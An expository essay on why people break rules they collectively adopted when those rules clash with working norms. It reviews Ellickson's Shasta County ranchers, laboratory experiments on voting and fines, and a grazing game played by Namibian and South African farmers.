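# Why collectively adopted rules are broken when they conflict with working norms

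## Rules, working norms and compliance

People who share a resource or a line of work often write rules for themselves, and often break them. Greed and weak enforcement explain many of these breaches. Others are harder to explain because the person who breaks the rule is worse off for it. In some of those cases, the rule seems to conflict with how people are used to working.

Vollan, Prediger and Frölich (2013), in *Co-managing common pool resources*, describe such a case. In 2007 they had farmers in Namibia and South Africa play a grazing game for real money, in groups of five that shared two imaginary pastures. After ten rounds, each group voted for one of three rules. Most groups chose rotation, which closes one pasture at a time so that its grass can recover. When the open pasture was in good condition and the closed one was worn out, a player who obeyed could earn 8 tokens. A player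 who grazed the closed pasture could earn at most 3, or 2.5 on average, since one breach in six cost the player the round's earnings. Some farmers grazed the closed pasture anyway, and most of the breaches came from the groups that had looked after their pastures best before the vote.

### The terms

A collectively adopted rule is a written rule that people choose by vote or agreement, or that an organisation chooses on behalf of its members. Choice by an organisation is the weakest form of collective adoption. AI companies adopt their safety frameworks (published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger) in this way, and most of the engineers bound by them have not voted on them. Findings about farmers who did vote on their rules therefore apply only partly to such companies.

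Compliance means doing what the rule requires, for whatever reason. A herder who stays off a closed pasture because he has no animals that week complies as fully as one who agrees with the closure. A high compliance rate therefore does not show that people accept the rule.

A working norm is a shared expectation, which may be unwritten, among people who do the same work about how to do it properly. Posner and Rasmusen (1999), in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, define a norm more broadly, as a social rule that does not depend on government to issue or enforce it. Their definition includes a country club's regulations, which would be collectively adopted rules if the members or their committee wrote them. Their list of what can happen to people who violate a norm is more useful here. The violation itself may harm the violator, as when someone drives on the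 wrong side of the road and crashes. He may feel guilt or shame, or reveal something about himself that he would rather hide. One particular person may make some sacrifice to punish him, or many people may punish him, for instance by no longer inviting him to dinner.

Unlike most of the others, guilt can work without a witness. The farmers in the grazing game wrote their choices on cards privately, so whatever kept them grazing the old way had to work without anyone knowing whom to blame.

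A habit is a routine that people or their tools follow by default, whether or not anyone thinks it right. A herder who always takes his animals out by the same gate has a habit. If his neighbours would think worse of him for using another gate, there is a working norm about which gate to use. Habits and working norms look alike to an outside observer, which makes it harder to explain why a rule failed.

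### Rules on paper and rules in use

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied shared resources, distinguished rules on paper from rules in use. Rules in use are what the people involved understand they must, must not or may do if they are to avoid sanctions. They may match the written rules or have nothing to do with them.

Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, found a wide gap between rules and working norms among the ranchers of Shasta County, in northern California. A state statute let the county's elected supervisors decide, area by area, who was liable for damage by stray cattle. In "open range" a cattle owner owed nothing if his animals wandered by accident onto unfenced land, while in "closed range" he owed for the damage even if he had been careful. Residents petitioned and quarrelled over these designations, and Ellickson, a law professor, wanted to know whether they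 changed how neighbours treated one another.

As far as he could find, they did not. In open and closed range alike, nearly everyone held that an owner is responsible for his animals and that a good neighbour puts up with small losses. A landowner who found a stray telephoned its owner, who fetched it and apologised. People kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom, and a debt over grass could cancel one over water. One rancher paid for a neighbour's ruined corn because he "felt responsible", and the type of range would have made no difference to him. If an owner did not care what people thought, neighbours moved from gossip to threats against his animals. In most years nobody in the county filed a private lawsuit over straying livestock.

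Ignorance of the law is part of the explanation. Ellickson met nobody with a complete working knowledge of the trespass rules, and the judges and lawyers were in some respects worse informed than the ranchers. But 21 of the 25 landowners he asked did know which kind of range they lived in (probably an unusually high share, because a political fight over the matter had just ended), and the knowledge made no difference to how they settled disputes. He argues that law is expensive to learn and enforce, while neighbours who expect to deal with one another for years over fences, water and fires can enforce a norm with little effort. He acknowledges that only 28 of his 73 interviews were with landowners, that he did not pick them at random, and that some of them may have flattered themselves. He checked their accounts against court files and what officials and insurance adjusters told him, and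 found that the adjusters also paid almost no attention to the type of range.

Most of the behaviour Ellickson describes is legal. A rancher in open range who pays for damage to his neighbour's corn gives more than the law requires, so the norm displaced the formal rule without anyone breaking it. People did break the law in some of the harsher ways they enforced norms. Killing a neighbour's trespassing cattle is a crime in California, yet six landowners volunteered that they had threatened to do it, and Ellickson identified two people who had shot animals. Victims of repeated trespass felt justified in killing the animals, particularly if they had given a warning first.

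The ranchers still feared closures because they believed a closure would weaken their position when a motorist hit one of their animals. A passing motorist is usually a stranger with no favors or debts to settle with the rancher and no local reputation to protect, so it makes sense that the written rule mattered more in these disputes.

### The social dilemma

Neighbours in Shasta County could mostly settle matters between two people at a time, which is harder with a shared pasture. A pasture of this kind is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep people out and that whatever one user takes leaves less for the others. Fisheries, forests and groundwater are also common-pool resources. The term applies whether the resource belongs to a government, a company, a village or nobody.

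The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders on a pasture open to all will ruin it. Ostrom put his story into numbers for two herders, in a passage that Teaching American History's *Reflections on the Commons* reproduces. Call the number of animals that the meadow can feed L. A herder restrains himself if he grazes L/2 animals, and overgrazes if he puts out as many as he can sell at a profit. The first herder's profit depends on what both of them do:

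| | Second herder restrains | Second herder overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| First herder restrains | 10 | −1 |
| First herder overgrazes | 11 | 0 |

If the second herder holds back, the first earns 11 by overgrazing and 10 by holding back. If the second overgrazes, the first earns 0 by overgrazing and loses 1 by holding back. Overgrazing is better by one unit either way. The second herder faces the same payoffs, so both overgraze and earn nothing, although each would have earned 10 if both had held back.

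A rule can change this if it carries a penalty. Suppose the two agree to graze L/2 each, and an inspector catches one breach in six. A fine of 6 units then costs a rule-breaker one unit per breach on average, which cancels the gain, and any larger fine makes obedience the better choice. With a smaller fine, or no inspector, each still does better by breaking the rule.

The grazing farmers gave up 8 tokens for an expected 2.5, so they fit badly with the standard explanation that people break rules about shared resources because they gain from it.

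The herder game also assumes that the two herders choose separately and cannot make binding agreements. Real users can talk, watch one another and change the rules, and Ostrom collected many cases in which they had done so for generations. She first hoped to find specific rules that went with success, but there were too many (27 kinds just for deciding who may use a resource), and what worked in one place failed in another. So she looked for broader regularities in the systems that had lasted, and called them design principles.

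Two of the principles in *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* bear on why people break collective rules that conflict with working norms. One is that the rules on how much each user may take "are related to local conditions", and the other is that most of the people the rules affect belong to the group that can modify them. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies in 2009, and about two-thirds supported the principles as a set. That is decent support, but comparing systems that lasted with systems that failed cannot show what any one principle contributes.

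The grazing game suggests that the second principle does not guarantee the first. Local people presumably know local conditions, but they may still choose rules that don't suit them. However, the game only partly met the second principle, because the farmers had to pick one of three ready-made rules and could neither amend it afterwards nor reject all three. Voting on a rule once gives people less control over it than being able to change it if it turns out badly.

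### Four explanations of a breach

When people break a rule that they or their representatives adopted, there are at least four explanations to consider, and they predict different things.

Temptation is the personal gain from breaking a rule, after allowing for the chance and consequences of getting caught. If temptation explains the breaches, they should cluster where the gain is largest and become rarer when inspections become more frequent or fines heavier. In the farmers' game, a player who spares a good pasture now may hope to graze it later, so a loss in the current round does not by itself rule out self-interest. But all five players would share that later benefit, while the player who spares the pasture bears the loss alone.

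People may also break a rule because they lack a sense of ownership, meaning that they see the rule as imposed from outside rather than as their own. Vollan and colleagues cite Pranab Bardhan's study of 48 irrigation systems in India, where maintenance was worse if farmers thought that a local elite had made the rules. This fits the ownership explanation, but villages where an elite writes the rules probably also differ from their neighbours in wealth or trust, which could explain the neglected canals. A better test is to give similar groups the same rule, letting some vote on it and imposing it on the rest. The extra compliance among the voters is the effect of voting. Within a single group, researchers can check whether the people who voted against the rule are the ones who break it.

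Sometimes people break a rule because of faulty procedures or tools. They may never have heard of the rule or may have misread it, or the form, gate or software they work with may make the forbidden act the default. These breaches should be found among people who support the rule and are surprised to learn that they broke it. They should become less common after the wording is clarified or the default is changed, even if what people gain from breaking the rule and what they think of it stay the same. Breaches caused by habit are mostly of this kind.

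Norm conflict occurs when obeying a rule means acting against a working norm. It produces a more unusual pattern of violations than the other causes of rule-breaking. We would expect the most violations from the people who hold the norm most strongly, who may well be the most conscientious members of the group. They would break the rule only where it conflicts with the norm, accept some loss to do so, and be ready to defend what they did.

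Posner and Rasmusen give an example of how guilt can keep someone honest. An employee has a job worth 40 to her and could steal 30 without anyone finding out. She stays honest if her guilt would outweigh the 30 she would gain. Her guilt supports the rule, but when a rule conflicts with a norm, the guilt comes from obeying the rule. If a rotation rule requires a farmer to put animals on the last good pasture and he feels this is wrong, obeying earns him 8 tokens minus his guilt, while breaking the rule earns him 2.5. He will break it once his guilt outweighs the difference of 5.5 tokens.

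Nobody can observe that weight directly, which weakens the explanation, because a researcher can always claim afterwards that a norm must have outweighed the money. The claim means something only if there is evidence that the norm existed before the rule, preferably evidence that people expected it of one another. Vollan and colleagues inferred the norm from how the farmers had grazed in the ten rounds before the vote. This shows that the behaviour came first, but it is weaker evidence of a norm, because a farmer acting out of habit would have produced the same record.

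The same breach can have more than one explanation. The researchers suspect that many farmers voted for rotation because they liked the name, without looking closely at the details. They think the name appealed because agricultural advisers promote it and it recalls how the farmers' own communities once moved their herds. If so, the farmers adopted the rule through a misunderstanding and discovered the conflict only when they had to graze the one good pasture they had left.

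## Laboratory evidence on voting and compliance

The farmers who broke the rotation rule belonged to groups that had voted for it. This is puzzling because several laboratory experiments suggest that people are more likely to obey a rule when they have voted on it, at least under some conditions.

Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*, studied penalties too small to make compliance the more profitable choice. Such a penalty did not bring about compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance was much higher when the participants chose the penalty themselves.

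### Small fines and referendums

The experiment uses a public good, which benefits every member of a group whether or not they contributed to it. Tyran and Feld (2002) describe the game in *Why People Obey the Law*, an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment. Three strangers each receive 20 points and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each point in the pot returns half a point to every player, so contributing a point loses the contributor half a point but gains the group half a point overall. Each player ends with 20 points if all three contribute nothing and 30 if all three contribute everything.

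The rule required players to put in all 20 points and fined anyone who put in less. A player who contributed fully lost 10 points by doing so, whatever the others did. A fine of 4 therefore left someone who gave nothing 6 points better off than if he had obeyed, and a fine of 14 left him 4 points worse off. The experimenters imposed the fines on some participants and let others vote on them. The voters stated how much they would give for each possible number of yes votes from the other two members of their group. Everyone played once and anonymously, so fear of shaming or concern for reputation cannot explain what they did.

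A fine of 14 points stopped almost all free-riding (keeping one's own points while sharing in what the others give). A fine of 4 points made no significant difference when it was imposed, but groups that accepted the same fine in a referendum provided the public good about three times as efficiently as groups without a rule.

Tyran and Feld's explanation is that people treat a yes vote as a signal of what others will give. They asked players to predict what the others would give and paid them for correct predictions. Players expected more from the others if the rule had passed, and those who expected more gave more. This differs from an explanation based on ownership, since a player can obey because he expects the others to, without feeling that the rule is his.

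### Separating the vote from the voters

The result could also be due to selection. A fine passes only if at least two of the three members vote for it, and people who want everyone to contribute may contribute even without a fine. Groups that voted for the fine would then give more even if voting changed nobody's behaviour. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment to avoid this problem.

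In the experiment, 276 Brown University undergraduates played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, in changing pairs. If both players cooperated, each got 50 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 10 and the defector got 60. Defecting always gave a player a better result, whatever the other did, as overgrazing did for Ostrom's two herders. By the tenth round, only 7% of the students were cooperating.

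Each group then voted on whether to fine a lone defector 12 points, cutting his payoff from 60 to 48. With the fine in place, a player whose partner cooperates earns slightly more by cooperating too (50 against 48). But he gets only 10 if his partner defects, so he should cooperate only if he is at least about 94% sure his partner will too.

After the vote, the computer decided at random whether to count it. If the vote counted, the majority won, and the computer broke any tie. Otherwise, the computer decided at random whether to apply the fine. The students learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, but not the tally, and then played ten more rounds. Among the students who had voted for the fine, some therefore got it because their group chose it and others because the computer imposed it at random.

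Comparing these students with each other removes the selection problem. Traits that lead a person to vote for the fine, such as generosity or a good grasp of the game, should be equally common on both sides of the comparison. This would not hold if like-minded students had ended up in the same groups, because students in groups that chose the fine would then differ from the others in other ways. Dal Bó and colleagues checked for this and found that votes within a group were independent of one another.

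The table shows what share of the students playing with the fine cooperated in the first round after the vote. The number of students is in brackets.

| | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% (55) | 58% (33) |
| Voted against it | 41% (17) | 42% (31) |
| All students | 72% (72) | 50% (64) |

A simpler experiment would have produced only the bottom row, with its gap of 22 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from selection, since 76% of the students in the left-hand column had voted for the fine, compared with 52% in the right-hand column. Among students who had voted for the fine, the gap is 24 points, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.009). There is no gap among those who had voted against it.

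Dal Bó and colleagues also broke down the 55-percentage-point difference in cooperation between groups that voted for the fine and groups that voted against it. They attribute most of this, 36 points, to the fine itself, 14 to the group's having chosen it and 4 to selection. (The cooperation rates they report give 35 for the fine and 15 for the choice.) On either set of figures, the group's choice made the fine about 40% more effective.

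When a fine passes by vote, players also learn that others probably wanted it, and they may cooperate for that reason alone, as Tyran and Feld's explanation would suggest. To test this, the researchers ran further sessions with 148 students in 2009. The computer usually ignored the votes but told players whether at least two members of their group had voted for the fine. Among yes-voters who knew this and had the fine imposed on them, 62.5% cooperated, still well below 82%. By that measure, the information accounts for about a fifth of the effect of voting. However, this comparison is less reliable than the original one because it sets students from 2009 against students from 2006.

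The effect is also less certain than the main figures suggest. In groups that split two against two, luck alone decided whether the fine passed, so those groups can be compared directly. Over the last ten rounds, they cooperated 52% of the time if the vote had counted and 44% if the computer had imposed the fine. With six groups in one condition and five in the other, that difference could easily be chance. Among yes-voters, nearly all of the first-round gap came from students with lower maths scores, of whom 86% cooperated when the vote had counted and 38% when the computer had imposed the fine. Among students with higher scores, the rates were 77% and 76%. Dal Bó and colleagues take this as further evidence against the information account, because they would expect more sophisticated students to infer more from a vote. It could also mean that voting affects only some people, but the numbers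 are too small to tell.

Cooperating in this game is also not quite the same as complying with a rule. The instructions labeled the two actions 1 and 2 and never mentioned a fine, so a student who kept defecting broke no stated rule.

### Later tests

Some later experiments replicated the effect of voting and others did not. *The Democracy Effect* introduces another way to remove selection effects, which is to weight each type of voter by its share of the whole population. The effect still appears in the 2010 data with this method. But there was no effect in a new experiment in which participants worked at a task for pay and nobody's earnings depended on how hard the others worked. That would make sense if voting works mainly by changing what people expect of one another, since these participants had no reason to care what the others did.

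*Public Goods and Minimum Provision Levels* also found no benefit from voting, in this case on a binding minimum contribution. The minimum raised cooperation substantially, and by as much when an authority imposed it as when the group voted for it. But if players cannot give less than the minimum, they cannot break the rule, and a vote could only affect how much they give above it.

*Democracy and compliance in public goods games* (Gallier, 2020) presents the most direct challenge. Gallier took Tyran and Feld's game, with its 20 points and fine of 4, and added the random override from the Brown experiment. The computer could also reveal the result of the vote before overriding it, which let him separate the effect of knowing the result from the effect of the group making the decision.

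Gallier had reason to expect voting to have a large effect, because a weak fine leaves room for compliance to improve, whereas a severe fine produces high compliance however it is introduced. Groups that voted for the rule did contribute more than groups that voted against it, but most of the difference came from the rule itself. After he controlled for selection and information, voting had no effect on average.

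The average combines two effects that cancel out. Players who learned they had been outvoted, but whose votes the computer then ignored, tended to give less. When the majority's decision took effect, outvoted players were more willing to comply with the rule they had opposed, which offset this drop.

Gallier also describes earlier experiments in which voting reduced some contributions. In one by Matthias Sutter and Hannelore Weck-Hannemann, the rule obliged some members to give more than others. The members with heavier obligations gave less when the group had voted on the obligations than when the obligations came from outside. Tyran and Feld themselves found that contributions were lower when a group voted a rule down. Holding a referendum therefore carries some risk, because if it fails, everyone learns that many members do not want an obligation to contribute.

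### Voting and enforcement together

In the experiments with fines, the computer collected them automatically. People who share a forest or an irrigation canal often have to punish one another, which takes time and creates ill will, so they may not bother.

DeCaro, Janssen and Lee (2015), in *Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate*, studied voting and enforcement with a computer game in which groups shared a common-pool resource. At Indiana University, 160 undergraduates in 40 groups of four moved dots around a grid to collect tokens worth two cents each. New tokens grew fastest in cells surrounded by many others, and an empty field never recovered, so a group that harvested too quickly ruined the rest of the round. Each group played three four-minute rounds without a rule, three with one, and then three more with the same rule.

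Half of the 40 groups chose their rule by vote from a list. The options included waiting 60 seconds before harvesting, giving each player a quarter of the field, and having no rule. The experimenters gave each of the other 20 groups the same rule as one of the voting groups, so that the two halves had equally good rules. In ten of the 20 groups in each half, players could enforce the rule during the middle three rounds by spending one token to destroy two of someone else's. Every voting group chose to have a rule and stayed in the comparison, so selection is less of a problem here than in a referendum that may fail.

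Groups collected about 230 tokens a round before they had a rule and about 266 afterwards. DeCaro and colleagues estimate in their supplement that a perfectly managed field would yield about 548, so even with a rule, groups collected less than half of what was possible. The groups that both voted and could enforce improved the most. Groups with only a vote did no better than groups with neither a vote nor enforcement, and groups with only enforcement did not improve significantly.

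The researchers measured compliance by checking whether the group's rule allowed each token that a player took. In the middle rounds, the rules allowed about two-thirds of the tokens taken, on average. Compliance was highest in the groups with both voting and enforcement, and those groups mostly kept to their rules after the experimenters removed the power to punish. In the groups with an imposed rule and enforcement, compliance fell by 18% after that change, and the field was empty after about 125 seconds of each round, compared with about 210 seconds in the other three conditions.

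Players in the two enforcement conditions rarely punished anyone. Players in the ten groups that had voted punished someone 30 times, and those in the ten that had not voted did so 36 times, so the amount of punishment cannot explain why enforcement helped only the groups that had voted.

### Internalised motivation

DeCaro and colleagues explain the difference by internalised motivation, or how far a person endorses a behaviour because it matches their own values and desires. Someone who has internalised a rule still has a reason to follow it when punishment stops, unlike someone who obeyed only to avoid being punished.

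Between the phases, the students answered survey questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Students who had voted rated the procedure as fairer than those with an imposed rule did, and felt more in control of what they did (4.75 against 3.71). They were also more likely to say that they followed the rule because they believed in it (4.43 against 3.75). Students with both a vote and enforcement reported the greatest sense of security, which here means feeling that the rule made the task more predictable and protected them from uncertainty.

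DeCaro and colleagues use these answers to propose that voting makes people feel fairly treated, while enforcement assures them that others will not exploit them. With both in place, people come to endorse and accept the rule and feel closer to the group, so they keep obeying it without supervision. If someone else imposes the rule, people see enforcement as coercion, which weakens whatever reasons of their own they had for obeying.

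Right after the vote, students who had chosen their rule accepted it about as much as students who had it imposed on them (4.85 against 4.79). A difference appeared only after three rounds under the rule, when acceptance had fallen in most conditions but had held up better among students with both a vote and enforcement. So voting for the rule was not enough to make people attached to it; they also had to see it work. Voting and enforcement did not significantly change how guilty students said they would have felt if they had broken the rule, which suggests that a vote does not work mainly by strengthening conscience.

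The survey evidence is also weaker than the behavioural evidence. The experimenters assigned voting and enforcement at random, but they could not assign internalised motivation, so the evidence that it links voting and enforcement to compliance is correlational. The survey questions overlap too, because someone who agrees that a rule was "important" to have will probably agree that they support it, and it is hard to say which attitude produced the other.

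### People who voted against the rule

In 19 of the 20 voting groups, only two of the four members supported the winning rule, so half the students in those groups had voted against it. These students took tokens when the rule forbade it, while those who had voted for the rule mostly complied. The violations roughly offset the compliance, which explains why voting without enforcement achieved so little.

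With enforcement, the losing voters complied in the middle rounds even though they did not much like the rule. By the end of those rounds they seemed to accept it somewhat more, and they kept complying after the threat of punishment was gone. DeCaro and colleagues suggest that enforcement kept them complying long enough to see the benefits. The statistical support is modest because the rise in acceptance falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.075), and the analysis sorts students by how effective they expected the rule to be, which is only a rough guide to how they voted.

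At Brown, voting had no effect in the first round on the students who had voted against the fine. From the third round to the sixth, they cooperated more if their group had chosen the fine, partly because they kept meeting yes-voters who cooperated. After that the difference faded. Gallier's outvoted players, by contrast, responded to the fact that their own group had made the decision.

People who vote against a rule sometimes obey it more because of the vote, but less reliably than those who voted for it. They are more likely to obey if they can see others complying or if someone can punish them. Some may have misjudged the rule when they voted. In a review of experiments on democratic institutions, Dal Bó presents evidence that whether people vote for an efficient rule may depend on how well they understand the situation. Someone who voted no by mistake can change their mind after seeing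 the rule in operation, but this is harder for someone who thinks the rule requires something wrong.

### What the participants did not bring with them

The undergraduates at Brown and Indiana had no working norms for their tasks, which were choosing between action 1 and action 2 or collecting tokens from a grid. The experimenters intended this, and the instructions at Indiana called the rules "strategies" to avoid outside associations. The Indiana students had been collecting tokens for only about fifteen minutes, including practice, when they received a rule, so any routine they had formed was no older than that.

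Players therefore broke the rules mostly out of temptation, and partly because some believed a different rule would have worked better. In the public goods game, a player who broke the rule kept more points. The farmers in the grazing game lost money by breaking their rule, but they already had years of experience of how to treat a pasture. None of the student experiments included anyone who thought it was wrong to follow the rule.

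Participants bring some general norms into a laboratory. Gallier cites an experiment that Björn Vollan and others ran with students and workers in China, using Tyran and Feld's game. Cooperation was highest when the experimenters imposed the rule, which the researchers attribute to the importance of authoritarian norms in China. If they are right, the effect of voting depends on what people already believe about who should make rules. Such a belief differs from a working norm, which concerns how to do the job. DeCaro and colleagues caution that their findings may apply mainly to groups that start with little trust, such as undergraduates who have never met.

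Dal Bó and colleagues thus found the 14-point effect they attribute to voting among people who had little reason not to cooperate except the risk of losing points in the game. When a rule conflicts with a working norm, the effect of voting must also outweigh that norm. Measuring whether it does requires participants who already have such a norm, like the farmers and villagers in the field experiments.

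## Grazing rules chosen by farmers in Namibia and South Africa

In 2007, Vollan and colleagues ran a grazing game with 120 people who already knew shared pastures from daily life. They played in groups of five, with half of the 24 groups from Berseba in southern Namibia and half from Namaqualand in northern South Africa. People in both areas descend from the Nama tribe and keep animals on communal land, and under apartheid both areas were reserves or homelands for non-white people. Most participants owned livestock, though only 29% named it as their main source of cash.

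The researchers adapted a game that others had played with fishermen in Colombia and Thailand. They presented it as a decision about grazing so that people would act as they would on a real pasture. Each token was worth a quarter of a rand. Participants took home 28 rand on average, including 10 for turning up, at a time when a day of unskilled work paid 30 to 50 rand.

### The two pastures

In each round, every farmer chose pasture A or B and a grazing intensity of 0 (no animals), 1 (few) or 2 (many). The tokens they earned depended on the intensity and the pasture's condition.

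| | No animals | Light grazing (1) | Heavy grazing (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good pasture | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| Bad pasture | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Both pastures started good. Five or more units of grazing in one round turned a good pasture bad for the next. A bad pasture became good again after two consecutive rounds with no more than one unit of grazing in each. After each round, the experimenter announced how heavily the group had grazed each pasture and its new condition. The farmers could not talk to one another or see who had grazed where.

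Heavy grazing always earned one token more than light grazing. Five farmers who thought only of the current round would soon ruin both pastures and could then be stuck with them, earning at most 200 tokens between them in ten rounds. With no more than four units on each pasture, both would stay good and the group could earn 380, but the farmers would have to divide themselves between the pastures without talking. If everyone wore out one pasture while the other recovered and then moved across, the group would earn 300. Only one of the 24 groups found this pattern unaided, and the rotation rule later prescribed it.

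### How the researchers measured the norm

Vollan and colleagues measured the norm in the ten rounds before the vote, using only the rounds in which one pasture was good and the other had recently gone bad. By the start of round 3, 83% of the groups had reached this situation. A farmer could then earn 7 or 8 tokens by grazing the good pasture. Or he could spare it and earn 2 or 3 tokens by grazing the bad pasture, or nothing by keeping his animals at home.

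Farmers spared the good pasture about 45% of the time. The researchers calculated this rate for each group and split the groups at the median. In the twelve groups with the highest rates, called the conserving groups here, members spared the good pasture 57% of the time, and five of these groups had at least one good pasture throughout the ten rounds. In the other twelve, more than three-quarters of the choices were for the good pasture. Eleven of those groups were then stuck with two bad pastures, for about four rounds on average.

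The measure is rough. A farmer who put a few animals on the good pasture counts as not sparing it, although four farmers could do that without harming it. The measure may also reflect a personal sense of obligation as well as habit. Vollan and colleagues themselves define the norm as this sense of obligation rather than a shared expectation.

Some evidence from outside the game suggests that farmers share the expectation. Eleven of the twelve conserving groups were Namibian. In the Namibian area, overgrazing leaves clearly visible patches of bare soil that may yield nothing for years. In Namaqualand, it gradually changes the mix of plants, which is harder to notice. The researchers report that farmers ostracise people who deliberately degrade a pasture, and that this norm is stronger in Namibia because the damage there is easier to see.

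Prediger, Vollan and Frölich (2011), in *The impact of culture and ecology on cooperation*, compared the two countries and found that 42% of grazing areas in Namibia stayed in good condition, against 4% in South Africa. They attribute the difference partly to ecology and partly to history, because the Namibian farmers had managed their land together for longer and their traditional norms had survived. The Namibians' caution in the game therefore fits what is known about their lives, although nobody measured what each participant expected of the others.

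### Three rules and their results

After round 10, each farmer voted privately for one of three rules. If no rule had a majority, the group voted again on the two that remained.

- Rotation closed pasture A for two rounds, then B for two rounds, and so on.
- The lottery used a die to assign each farmer to A or B, afresh in every round.
- The quota let farmers graze either pasture, but only at intensity 0 or 1.

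Under all three rules, the experimenter threw a die each round, which gave anyone who broke the rule a one-in-six chance of losing that round's earnings.

Rotation won half of the first-round votes and the quota only a fifth. Fourteen groups ended up with rotation, seven with the lottery and three with the quota. The table shows the share of decisions in which farmers broke each rule, and how many farmers earned more than they had without a rule.

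| Rule | Groups | Breaches, conserving groups | Breaches, other groups | Farmers who earned more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 14 | 17.4% | 3.1% | 61% |
| Lottery | 7 | 4% | 7.3% | about 20% |
| Quota | 3 | 18% | 31% | 80% |

Of the rules they chose, the farmers followed the lottery most closely but gained the least from it, because it rarely gives a bad pasture the rest it needs to recover. If all farmers graze where they are assigned by the die, a bad pasture can rest only when at most one farmer is assigned to it. That happens in 6 of the 32 possible assignments, or about 19% of rounds, and the chance of two such rounds in a row is under 4%. In the non-conserving groups that chose the lottery, no bad pasture recovered.

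Farmers broke the quota more often than any other rule, but it improved the pastures most. Five farmers who graze lightly ruin a pasture only if they all pick the same one, which happens one time in 16 if they choose at random, so the quota can still work if it is occasionally broken. The one conserving group that adopted it had almost two good pastures per round afterwards, compared with about one before. Three groups in all is thin evidence, but it shows that a rule can succeed even when people often break it.

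Rotation raised the non-conserving groups' earnings by about 8 tokens a round, from about 15. The conserving groups had been earning about 18 and gained almost nothing.

Vollan and colleagues attribute the conserving groups' failure to improve to the high number of breaches, but the arithmetic of the game only partly supports this. If all five farmers obey the rotation rule and graze, they put at least five units on the one open pasture, which is enough to ruin it. That pasture is then bad for its second open round, while the closed pasture recovers. The group therefore has one good pasture every second round, or an average of half a pasture per round. This was a clear improvement for the non-conserving groups, which had averaged about 0.2. The conserving groups already averaged almost one good pasture per round, so full obedience would have left them with less good pasture unless some members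 had kept their animals at home.

They would have earned more by following the rotation rule, though. A group that follows it fully earns between 22.5 and 27.5 tokens a round, depending on how heavily its members graze. To earn this, the farmers would have had to wear out the last good pasture repeatedly.

### What it cost to break the rotation rule

The table shows a farmer's choices if pasture A is good and open and pasture B is bad and closed. The expected earnings from breaking the rule are reduced by one-sixth to allow for inspection.

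| Choice | Breaks the rule? | Expected tokens | Units added to the good pasture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graze A heavily | No | 8 | 2 |
| Graze A lightly | No | 7 | 1 |
| Keep animals at home | No | 0 | 0 |
| Graze B heavily | Yes | 3 × 5/6 = 2.5 | 0 |
| Graze B lightly | Yes | 2 × 5/6 ≈ 1.7 | 0 |

Counting the next round's earnings does not close the gap of 5.5 tokens between obeying and breaking the rule. Suppose A has just opened and the other four farmers graze it lightly, so that this farmer's decision determines whether it survives. If he obeys the rule and joins them with many animals, he earns 8 now and 3 in the next round, when the pasture is bad, for a total of 11. If he breaks it and grazes B lightly, he expects 1.7 now and can earn 8 in the next round, for a total of about 9.7. Breaking the rule also lets each of the other four earn up to 5 tokens more in the second round. He might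 therefore break the rule if he cared about the group, though he would obey it if he thought only of himself.

The table also shows that a farmer could follow both the rule and the norm, but only by staying at home and earning nothing. A farmer who had decided to spare the last good pasture could earn more by grazing the closed one. The penalty was no deterrent, because losing the round's earnings left him no worse off than staying at home. The norm explains why farmers gave up 8 tokens, and self-interest can explain why some of them then grazed the closed pasture for 2.5 tokens instead of earning nothing.

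The next table covers only the groups that adopted rotation, in rounds with one good pasture and one that had recently gone bad. If the rule had changed how the conserving groups grazed, the change should have appeared in these rounds.

| | Stayed at home | Grazed the bad pasture | Grazed the good pasture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserving groups, before the rule | 41% | 21% | 38% |
| Conserving groups, under rotation | 35% | 23% | 42% |
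| Other groups, before the rule | 6% | 15% | 79% |
| Other groups, under rotation | 5% | 0% | 95% |

The non-conserving groups followed the rule, and nobody in them grazed the bad pasture any more. The conserving groups carried on almost as before, but their way of sparing the good pasture, which had been permitted, now usually broke the rule.

The same pattern holds for individuals. The more often a farmer had spared the good pasture in the first ten rounds, the more likely he was to break the rotation rule later. Whether he had voted for the rule made no detectable difference. This result counts against the ownership explanation and differs from the Indiana experiment, where the breaches came mainly from students who had voted for something else.

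Punishment had little effect. Farmers the inspector caught in one round were more likely than others to break the rule in the next, presumably because the inspector tended to catch persistent rule-breakers. Repeated penalties seem to have discouraged them somewhat. Eight of the 120 participants lost their earnings more than once, and six of those eight belonged to conserving groups under rotation.

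Vollan and colleagues also conclude that older farmers were more likely to break the rule, and that the conflict is therefore partly between generations, but their regression does not clearly support this. It includes age and age squared, and the printed coefficients imply that the likelihood of breaking the rule rises with age until somewhere between the early twenties and the late thirties, then falls.

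The small stakes limit what we can conclude from the farmers' losses. Giving up 5.5 tokens cost a farmer about 1.4 rand, less than a twentieth of a day's wage. The breaches show that some people will pay a little to graze as they think right, or at least as they are used to. Nobody knows how many would have done so if it had cost them a week's income.

### Why farmers voted for the rule they broke

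Farmers who had spared good pasture were no less likely than others to vote for rotation. If they had foreseen that the rule would send all five farmers in their group onto the last good pasture, they would probably have avoided it. This is the best evidence for the researchers' view that people voted for rotation because of its name.

Besides the advisers' support and the memory of older herding practices, communal farmers had another reason to choose rotation. Commercial farmers in both areas move their herds between fenced camps and earn more than communal farmers do. In an earlier survey in the Namibian area, half the farmers thought rotational grazing was possible on communal land. Falk, Vollan and Kirk (2012) found that 78% of respondents in southern Namibia claimed to practise it already, while only 12% said they controlled the size of their herds.

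But farmers may have meant something different by "rotation". Vollan and colleagues suggest that people in the area move their animals at the first signs of damage. The rule in the game followed a fixed schedule and kept everyone on a pasture for two rounds, even after it had gone bad. A farmer could sincerely support rotation and still think the game's rule was wrong.

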